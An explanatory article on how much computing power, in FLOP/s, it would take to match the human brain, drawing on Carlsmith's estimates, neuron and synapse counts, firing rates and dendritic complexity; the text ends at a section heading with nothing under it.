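# Computing power and the human brain: how far does hardware limit AI?

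## What is being compared when a computer is measured against a brain?

Computing power is the amount of calculation a machine can do in a given time. Engineers can measure it directly for a computer, but researchers can only estimate it for the human brain, and their estimates span many powers of ten. Much of this work aims to judge when artificial intelligence (AI) might match human abilities. The comparison also appears in a popular explanation of AI's failings, which is that computers process less information than a brain does. This explanation is ambiguous because "computers" could mean one chip or all the chips in the world, and there is no agreed way to estimate the brain's computing power.

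### Units of computing

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a format like scientific notation. Working out a bill for three items, each with a price and a quantity, takes three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a program that works out a thousand such bills every second runs at 5,000 FLOP/s.

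*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates that the V100, a graphics chip that then cost about $10,000, performs roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations a second. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Chips can store numbers at high or low precision, and low-precision arithmetic uses less energy. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that each halving of precision improves energy efficiency by two to four times, so a chip's advertised speed depends partly on the precision its maker chose to quote.

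AI uses FLOP for training and for inference. Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs that multiply their inputs by a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and add up the results. Training is the one-time process that sets those parameters, usually by running the network on many examples and correcting it. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Training takes far more FLOP than a single inference. ResNet-152, a network that recognises images, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but Carlsmith reports that its training took about 10^19, a billion times more. A V100 at full speed would classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in a little over a day.

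Besides doing arithmetic quickly, a computer has to hold its numbers in memory and move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. If it cannot do this fast enough, those circuits sit idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and data movement, so his figures alone cannot show whether a particular machine has enough of either.

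### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. A neuron receives signals mostly through branching extensions called dendrites. If the incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches at its far end and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike can trigger a release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with past activity on both sides of the synapse, which is one of the ways a brain learns.

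The parameters of an artificial neural network are loosely comparable to these weights, and the design was inspired by real neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the first artificial neural network to their description. Real neurons also signal in other ways, for example through chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells.

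The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men. Goriely calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that such a small sample supports an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, found an average of 67 billion. Lent, whose group did the later study, defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) but recommended using it with caution. The dispute hardly affects estimates of computing power, since even Goriely's outer limits, 61 and 99 billion, differ by less than a factor of two.

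The number of synapses is less certain. Carlsmith uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15 (100 trillion to a quadrillion). *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*, a review of cortical circuits, fits the lower end. It gives about 100 trillion spines, the small bumps on dendrites that receive synapses, for the human cortex alone, and up to about 30,000 synapses for a single large cortical neuron.

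### Three comparisons in one claim

The popular claim runs together three comparisons, and AI could come out behind on one of them and ahead on another.

The most natural comparison is between one running AI system and one brain, both measured as rates, in FLOP/s. This requires deciding what counts as one system, which is less obvious for software than for people. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that one model on one cluster of chips might hold the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. Crediting each friend with the whole cluster gives it a hundred times as much computing power as dividing the cluster equally among them.

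One can also compare all the world's computers with a single brain. Sharma estimated the world's AI computing for 2024 from electricity use. Data centres drew about 4.7 × 10^10 watts. Sharma divided this by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads, assumed that 5 to 30 per cent of the remainder went on AI-type work, and took 10^12 FLOP for each joule of energy. This gives between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If a brain runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, the central figure Sharma adopted, the total equals between 180,000 and 1.1 million brains. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it equals ten times as many. Sharma treats these numbers as upper limits on physical capacity, not as a count of minds. They also don't show how much of the total any single system can use.

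Training compute is measured as a total, in FLOP, so its counterpart is everything a brain computes over the years in which a person learns. That total is the brain's rate multiplied by the seconds lived, which come to about a billion by the age of 32. A system could run on fewer FLOP/s than a brain and still have used more FLOP in training than the brain did in learning. This is easy to imagine given a network like ResNet-152, which takes little compute to run but a lot to train.

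### Why the brain has no single FLOP/s figure

These comparisons need a figure for the brain, but nothing in a neuron is recognisably a floating-point operation. An analyst who counts some other event and converts it has to choose which event to treat as the basic operation, and there are many candidates. Ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses. "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it," Carlsmith writes. Sharma agrees that the question of what to count has "no canonical answer" and traces a hundredfold spread in the literature to the choice of which neural events to include.

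Carlsmith distinguishes four things people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. The simplest, task performance, is the fewest FLOP/s any program would need to do the cognitive tasks a brain can do. The program can work in any way and need not be conscious. A task here means producing certain outputs from given inputs, often within a time limit, such as writing code that solves a described software problem within an hour. This minimum FLOP/s figure would be the most useful one for judging whether hardware limits AI, but it depends on how efficient the best possible program would be, and the brain gives only indirect evidence about that.

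One can also require the program to work roughly as the brain does. This makes neuroscience more directly relevant, but one must then decide how similar the two have to be. Requiring the program to simulate every molecule is presumably too strict. Requiring it to copy only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, and letting it do everything inside each in the most efficient way possible, seems too lax. Any line in between looks arbitrary. The same difficulty arises with computer chips. Carlsmith takes the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, running the game Donkey Kong, and asks what a program would have to copy to play the game as that chip does. It might be each transistor, the logic gates, or only the overall layout, and the question has no single answer even though engineers understand the chip at every level.

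Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, draw a related distinction between simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, and emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would most likely invent a childhood memory if asked about one missing from the diary. A true emulation would contain the memory itself, or report that it had none. There is no reason to expect the two to require the same number of FLOP/s, and even an emulation reproduces the brain only down to a chosen level of biological detail.

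Another way to narrow the question is to consider only systems that somebody could find. These might be the first such systems that people will build, or ones that a particular training method or a search resembling evolution would produce. Carlsmith leans towards the first human-built systems because they are the most relevant to forecasting. But using this version requires knowing what kinds of training lead to what kinds of ability, which is much of what a forecaster wants to find out.

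The last concept relies on analogies with engineered computers. Asking how many additions and multiplications the brain's biophysics literally carries out raises the problem of what to count again. Carlsmith considers it more promising to ask how many FLOP/s would suffice for any useful task that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get the brain to perform. This version gives a sensible answer for a V100 chip: about 10^14 FLOP/s, its actual speed, whereas simulating the chip's transistors would take far more. But "programming" a brain could mean talking to its owner or altering the cells directly, and at some point the programmer is turning the brain into a different device rather than using it. Carlsmith finds none of the four concepts particularly satisfying.

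### Enough is not the same as required

His own estimates address the more modest question of how many FLOP/s would be enough. He explains the difference with a bridge analogy. Suppose builders want to put a brick bridge across a river and have only one existing bridge to learn from. If that bridge is brick, they can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough. They still don't know the minimum, because they have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. If the existing bridge is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel, and so find a number of bricks that would be enough. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer unless more is specified.

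Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent. The second figure is a million times the first, but they are compatible because the first is an estimate of what would be enough and the second concerns what might turn out to be necessary.

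For some tasks, the computing power that is enough to match the brain may be close to the minimum required. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that the brain performs at least a few tasks nearly as efficiently as possible, and that these tasks use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. If it is right, an estimate of the brain's computing power would also be evidence about the minimum.

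If a machine has more FLOP/s than would be enough to match a person, a lack of arithmetic speed cannot be what stops it from doing so. If it has fewer, the shortfall may not matter, because a better design might need less. A computer that runs at fewer FLOP/s than some estimate for the brain is therefore not necessarily too slow.

### Hardware needs software

Even a computer with ample FLOP/s needs the right program, which may be very hard to write. This is the basic objection to predicting AI's abilities from hardware alone. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made well-known forecasts centred on hardware, both recognised it.

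Carlsmith uses "software" to mean trained models as well as programs that people write by hand. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go over about five million games. The software objection is therefore partly about hardware, because a machine fast enough to run a capable system may be far too slow to train it. But training also needs suitable data and a method that leads to the ability in question.

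Computing power is almost certainly not the obstacle to simulating *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Researchers have had a map of the connections between those neurons since 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire nervous system on the scale of an insect's. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith could not point to a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that newer models reproduced specific behaviours. They say modellers mainly lack recordings and wiring maps from the same animal, and evidence about which biological details a model can safely leave out.

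## How many operations per second would it take to reproduce what neurons and synapses do?

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power, which Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, is to count events in its cells and multiply by the arithmetic needed to model each event. The models don't have to include everything inside a cell, because a neuron can influence the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore replace the neuron, and a full set of such models should be able to do what the brain does.

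The total covers ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and the brain's less familiar kinds of signal. Ordinary signalling includes each spike's effect at every synapse it reaches and the process inside each neuron that determines whether it fires.

### How often spikes reach synapses

The calculation starts with how often spikes arrive at all the brain's synapses combined. These number 10^14 to 10^15. If each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the total is 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second.

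Older estimates assumed faster firing. Ralph Merkle in 1989 and Carver Mead in 1990 both used about ten spikes a second, and Nick Bostrom in 1998 used a hundred. Otherwise they and several others did much the same calculation. Their answers run from about 10^12 to 10^17, in various units, and Carlsmith attributes most of the spread to different synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence for the method, since they all used it.

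A neuron can fire more than a hundred times a second in a burst, but the brain does not have enough energy for most of its neurons to sustain that rate. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) calculates the average rate that the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can sustain. Cells use a molecule called ATP for energy, and brain scans of glucose use imply that the cortex consumes about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Half of this powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium ions across cell membranes. Keeping cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10^21 molecules a minute, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for restoring the ions that spikes displace. Restoring the ions displaced by one spike uses 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, mainly because each spike sets off currents at thousands of synapses. Dividing the remaining energy by the energy used per spike, and then by 19 billion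 cortical neurons, gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron, or about one every six seconds.

Some of the inputs come from rats and were scaled up to the larger human neuron, so Lennie repeated the calculation with assumptions that all make spikes use less energy or make more energy available. The average rose to 0.94 spikes a second. On his best estimates, a rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and a rate of 13 would use more than the whole body. A hundred spikes a second would take 79 times the normal energy supply. *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing*, a review of the calculation by the research group AI Impacts, concludes that the average is unlikely to be much above one spike a second.

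Recordings from living brains often show higher firing rates, but electrodes tend to pick out active neurons. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them. The energy argument has a bigger gap because it covers only the cortex, while about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Carlsmith applies the low rate to the whole brain. He considers an average of ten spikes a second possible but unlikely, and it would raise the top of his range tenfold.

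The synapse count and the firing rate are also linked. Lennie uses a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives 17,500 for each cortical neuron and about 3.3 × 10^14 for the cortex. At 0.16 spikes a second, these synapses would receive about 5 × 10^13 spikes a second. If there are more synapses than this, each spike uses more energy and the sustainable rate is lower, so the brain is unlikely to combine the highest synapse count with the highest firing rate.

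Recent work still uses counts in the same range. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a supercomputer simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and Sharma gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for the cortex.

### What one spike costs to model

The simplest estimate is one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, because a program can add the synaptic weight to a stored value for the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks use two operations per input, because they multiply each input by a weight before adding it. Those inputs resemble firing rates, which summarise several spikes. A single spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program can add the weight without multiplying it first.

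These additions do not have to be very precise. One estimate is that a neuron's membrane voltage has six to seven bits of resolution. Another is that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths, though other work suggests that some synapses have only two strengths. A standard FLOP handles 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, so the brain estimate is best compared with a chip's low-precision speed.

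A spike causes a synapse to release neurotransmitter only some of the time, with a probability that ranges from below 0.1 at some release sites to above 0.9 at others. A program can imitate this by drawing random numbers, which Paul Christiano thinks would take little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

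The current that a spike lets into the next neuron also rises and fades over several milliseconds, which affects how nearby spikes combine. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for this response and at least ten more for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and five spikes a second, his estimate comes to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Five spikes a second is well above the rate possible under Lennie's energy figures. At one spike a second, the total would be 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

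Modeling the fading currents takes fewer operations if each neuron keeps running totals of its inputs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) estimates the computation for a model with two totals per neuron, one for excitatory input, which makes the neuron more likely to fire, and one for inhibitory input, which makes it less likely. Updating both takes about eight operations per time step. For 10^11 neurons and a thousand steps a second, that is 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, however many spikes arrive. This works because inputs that fade at the same rate can share one total. The model leaves out any differences in timing between synapses of the same type, as well as where on the neuron each input arrives.

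Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP and leaves room for other complications. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that arrive at synapses each second would require 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### What it costs to decide when a neuron fires

In many simulations, the firing decision, the step from inputs to a spike, requires roughly as many updates as the synapses do. A neuron has thousands of synapses, but each needs updating only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, whereas the simulation recalculates the state of every neuron a thousand or more times a second.

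The number of operations per second then depends on the neuron model. The simplest is the threshold unit common in artificial networks, which adds up its inputs and produces no output if the sum is too low. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations, one for the neuron's voltage and one for its slower recovery after a spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the flow of ions through channels in the membrane. The table shows Carlsmith's figures for each model, scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

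| Neuron model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 10^17 |

The more detailed models need more computation because each step takes more arithmetic and there are more steps. Hodgkin-Huxley needs about nine times as many operations per step as Izhikevich's model and ten times as many steps. The operation counts for these two models come from a 2004 comparison by Izhikevich, who argued that his own model could reproduce the firing behaviours of the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

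The length of the step depends partly on the method of calculation. One study found that simulated networks of simple "integrate-and-fire" neurons, which accumulate input until they reach a threshold, needed steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to synchronise correctly. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* notes that the basic version of this model has an exact solution between spikes, which a program can use instead of many small steps. Sarpeshkar counts the operations for a firing decision only when the neuron fires. At his 1,200 FLOP per decision and one spike a second, 10^11 neurons would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the Hodgkin-Huxley figure in the table.

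Carlsmith thinks that simulating every neuron with a Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require. Simple models have had some success at predicting when neurons fire. In one review, they correctly predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60 to 100 per cent in a fast-firing type of inhibitory cell. These tests were easier than predicting firing in the brain, because the experimenters injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, bypassing the dendrites. Models that use a deep neural network to imitate a neuron with its dendrites can require far more computation than anything in the table.

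Small circuits with a known function offer another kind of evidence. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that drive its muscles, and Hodgkin-Huxley-type models without dendrites reproduce those rhythms well. Very different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties produce much the same rhythm, which suggests that a model need not copy each value exactly. However, Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, points out that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between modes of operation. In a locust circuit that helps the animal avoid collisions, the complicated biophysics of one neuron seems to amount to taking a logarithm, multiplying and adding, which a program could do directly without modelling the membrane.

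### Learning

The figures so far treat every synaptic weight as fixed. Tying a shoelace may require little learning, but brains also learn to do new things, so the estimate has to include learning.

Researchers don't agree on how the brain learns, and Carlsmith compares several candidate explanations. In the simplest, Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side, which takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network with fixed weights. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning does not quickly erase old memories. Carlsmith estimates, with great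 uncertainty, that this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30.

Many of the physical changes involved in learning are slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines disappeared and formed over two weeks. Even a calculation that takes many operations adds little to the total if it happens this rarely. But a slow change in a synapse may depend on quantities that change quickly. Some synapses adjust their strength according to the order and timing of spikes only a few milliseconds apart, and a model may have to track this timing even when the strength ends up the same.

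Energy use gives a rough check, assuming that processes that do more computing use more energy. Carlsmith calculates from Lennie's figures that ordinary neuron signalling takes over half of the cortex's energy, which would leave less than half for learning and everything else. However, he appears to double-count the 13 per cent used for spikes. Lennie attributes 28 per cent to maintaining neurons' resting voltage, 13 per cent to spikes, and less than 1 per cent to each of two smaller items, for a total of a little over 40 per cent. Learning could therefore use somewhat more energy than ordinary signalling. This correction hardly matters in an estimate that spans four powers of ten, and energy is in any case only a loose guide to the arithmetic a model would need.

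Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same range as for the spike's immediate effect. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, argued for a higher figure because the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Learning is among the least certain parts of the calculation. The low figures depend on brains learning by methods that need about as little computation as the ones researchers already know.

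### Chemical signals, glia and electrical synapses

Some of the brain's other signals clearly affect behaviour, but even an essential process can take little arithmetic to model.

Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that spread through the fluid between cells and can change how whole groups of neurons respond. They travel and act slowly, and in one part of the brain it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. A model could therefore represent these signals with far fewer updates than it needs for spikes at individual synapses.

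Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons and can influence behaviour, though neuroscientists long regarded them as support cells. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's actions are not working and then trigger a change in its behaviour. Astrocytes can respond to nearby neurons in about 120 milliseconds and can detect activity at a single synapse. If modelling a glial cell took as many operations as modelling a neuron, including glia would roughly double that part of the estimate. A human astrocyte may be in contact with some two million synapses, however, so modelling it could take more operations than modelling a neuron. The main argument against a higher figure is that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, by one estimate.

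Electrical synapses are harder to leave out of the estimate. They let current flow directly from one neuron into another, in either direction, in a fraction of a millisecond, so a model may have to update them at every time step. If the model runs a thousand steps a second and ordinary synapses each receive one spike a second, electrical synapses would have to be a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones to avoid dominating the computation. Neuroscientists believe they are much less common, but Carlsmith gives no count that would show whether they are rare enough. He leaves them out mostly because his impression is that experts regard their role as minor. One of the experts he consulted, Barak Pearlmutter, expected them to be easy to model.

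Carlsmith also considers but leaves out the electric fields around active neurons, unusual signals in axons, and blood flow. The fields typically shift a neighbouring neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts short of its firing threshold. Overall, he judges that none of these mechanisms adds much, though he acknowledges that experts may neglect some of them because they are hard to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, describing the functional importance of electrical synapses, glia and chemical modulators as poorly understood.

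### The total, and recent estimates

Spikes at synapses, firing decisions and learning each take up to about 10^17 FLOP/s to reproduce. The three upper figures add up to 3 × 10^17, but the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter, so Carlsmith keeps the range at 10^13 to 10^17. The low value comes from the fewest synapses, the slowest firing and one FLOP per spike. The high value is enough for 100 FLOP for each of 10^15 spike arrivals per second, or for a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron. The central value, 10^15, is halfway between them in powers of ten and is about what it takes to run Izhikevich's model for the whole brain.

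More recent figures mostly fall inside this range. Sharma puts the published estimates at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The low end includes only spikes that cross synapses, and the higher estimates add processing in the dendrites and then the slower activity of glia and chemical modulators. Sharma's low end is a hundred times Carlsmith's, though both describe it as a count of spikes at synapses.

The 2026 supercomputer simulation by Feng and colleagues ran at a sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This would equal the rate needed to simulate a brain in real time only if each second of simulated activity took exactly one second to compute. The slower the simulation ran, the more FLOP/s a real-time version would need. Neither the scale of the simulation nor its speed shows that the simulated brain can do what a person can.

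Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, arrive at a much higher figure, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They propose that the brain's basic unit is a "neural sphere", a group of neurons with their cell bodies on the surface and their connections inside. In their simulations, some small spheres settled into long, repeating patterns of activity, which they suggest the brain uses as memories. The estimate assumes that the whole brain works this way. Because their detailed examples contain only five or ten simulated neurons, the estimate is a weak reason to raise the top of the range by a factor of 60.

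### Every spike or every millisecond

The estimate depends most on whether we count operations for a synapse only when a spike arrives or at every time step. Switching from spikes to one-millisecond steps raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. By comparison, the ranges for the number of synapses and the firing rate each span a factor of 10, and the range for FLOP per spike spans a factor of 100. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses require 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. At one FLOP per update, the simplest possible model needs one to ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. At 100 FLOP per update, the total is 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

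Counting spikes is reasonable if nothing important happens at a synapse between them. A fixed weight needs no updating between spikes, and a quantity that fades by a known formula can be updated with a single calculation when the next spike arrives. Counting milliseconds makes more sense if the synapse contains many molecules that interact continuously and affect what the next spike does. Neuroscientists do not yet know how much of that molecular activity affects the tasks a brain performs.

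Some large simulations combine the two approaches. In 2009, a team that included IBM's Dharmendra Modha wrote a simulator that updated every neuron each millisecond but updated a synapse only when a spike reached it. The team still estimated that a human-scale version would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s to run in real time. Working simulators can therefore need much more computing power than one would estimate from a minimal count of spikes.

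### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

In a 2008 study of whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^43 FLOP/s, with the requirement rising quickly as the model includes more biology.

| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons, synapses and spikes | 10^18 |
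| Electrical activity within each neuron (electrophysiology) | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals within cells (metabolome) | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Most people at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation expected that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and the metabolome, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the requirements for the three levels they thought most plausible as 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The poll was informal, and its participants had a particular interest in brain emulation.

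Even the low end of the workshop's range is ten times Carlsmith's high value. Part of the difference is that Sandberg and Bostrom count computation at synapses for every time step. Their inputs for the spiking model are 10^15 components, ten FLOP per component per step, and a thousand steps a second. These multiply to 10^19 FLOP per second, and Carlsmith notes that their figure of 10^18 looks inconsistent with this. The goals also differ, because the workshop was considering emulation, while Carlsmith asks only how much computation would be enough for the brain's tasks. A model could leave out the chemistry of individual cells and still write a good essay, so the higher levels of emulation are not requirements for AI.

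### Trying the method on a computer chip

One way to test the mechanistic method is to apply it to a machine whose speed is known. The V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock ticks a second. Somebody who did not know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's real speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high, because a single multiplication takes many transistors working together.

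Programmers ran into a similar problem when they simulated a real chip, the MOS 6502, transistor by transistor. Their computer ran at about a billion clock cycles a second, but the simulated chip ran at only about a thousand, compared with about a million for the original.

Counts of spikes and synapses could overstate the brain's useful computing in the same way. Recordings suggest that a local network of several thousand neurons may vary in only about ten independent ways, possibly because single neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity. A digital computer could store that quantity as a single number, and Carlsmith thinks this might make the true requirement much smaller than his range. The comparison with a chip is limited, though, because neurons are made of smaller working parts, such as ion channels and proteins, so there is no particular reason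 to treat a synapse as the equivalent of a transistor.

The cerebellum has 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, but it uses less than 10 per cent of the brain's energy and may have a similarly small share of its synapses. Skills such as surgery or calligraphy probably depend on it. Some people are born without a cerebellum, and by some accounts a few of them have only mild impairments, but this does not justify cutting the estimate by 80 per cent.

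The opposite mistake is to choose a model too simple to do the brain's tasks. A program that tracked only the average electrical activity in each region of a V100 chip would need very little arithmetic, but it could not multiply two numbers. Carlsmith similarly points out that somebody could predict the common sounds, changes in volume and pattern of turn-taking in human speech without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. A neuron model that predicts most spikes might be missing something just as important. For most brain circuits, researchers cannot rule this out by checking whether the model still does the circuit's job, because they do not know what that job is.

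Simulations commonly record spikes only to the nearest millisecond, which would be too coarse for the owl's hearing. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, although their spikes last about a millisecond. Shortening the time steps to ten microseconds would preserve more of the timing, but a neuron model that now uses one-millisecond steps would then need a hundred times as many operations per second.

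## Are single neurons so complex that the estimate is far too low?

Most of the neuron models behind the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s treat a cell as a single point that adds up its inputs. Some neuroscientists think a neuron's branches do so much processing that each cell is more like a small neural network. If they are right, replacing a neuron might take far more arithmetic than those models use. The best-known result of this kind implies about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, 10,000 times the top of the range.

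### What dendrites do to incoming signals

Dendrites change signals on the way to the cell body, though the simplest models treat them as wires. Two inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a different effect from the same two inputs on separate branches. Dendrites also contain channels that open when the voltage rises, and these can set off a spike within a branch even if the cell does not fire. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use scarce energy, so dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

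Much of this processing depends on NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses that let current into the cell when neurotransmitter reaches them. The amount of current depends on the voltage already there, so the effect of one synapse depends on how active its neighbours are. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at different moments can interact. When enough neighbouring synapses are active, the current raises the voltage, which lets in more current, and the branch produces a large local jump in voltage called an NMDA spike.

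Dendrites can also do things that a simple adding unit cannot. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes calcium-driven spikes that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and smaller when it is stronger. A branch with such spikes can respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once, a function called exclusive-or. A unit that adds its inputs and fires above a threshold cannot do this, because if either input alone makes it fire, both together will too.

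This extra ability need not take much extra arithmetic. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to imitate a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, with units standing for dendritic branches feeding one output unit. The network explained 94 per cent of the variation in the model neuron's response, compared with 82 per cent for a single-layer network. However, it predicted average firing rates, not the timing of each spike.

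### A network that imitates one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict from a simulated neuron's input whether it would fire in each millisecond. The simulation was a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with branching dendrites and 12 ion channels in each section of dendrite. To get training data, they sent random spikes to synapses all over the simulated cell and recorded its output.

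They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. Ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, failed on the pyramidal cell even when they were large. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels, or artificial units, worked. This kind of network applies the same weights at every millisecond to a window of recent activity.

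The team measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The seven-layer network scored 0.991. After the team removed the NMDA receptors' current from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well, although the cell still had its branches and its other channels. A network with only four hidden units could imitate a single branch with nine synapses, even with NMDA receptors. The full cell was apparently harder to imitate because many such synapses interact across the whole dendritic tree.

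Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* reports that in the published version of the study, from 2021, matching one real neuron took five to eight layers and about 1,000 artificial neurons. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers. His co-author Michael London warned against concluding that a real neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one, because it is unclear how a network's depth relates to its complexity.

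### From one cell to 10^21 FLOP/s

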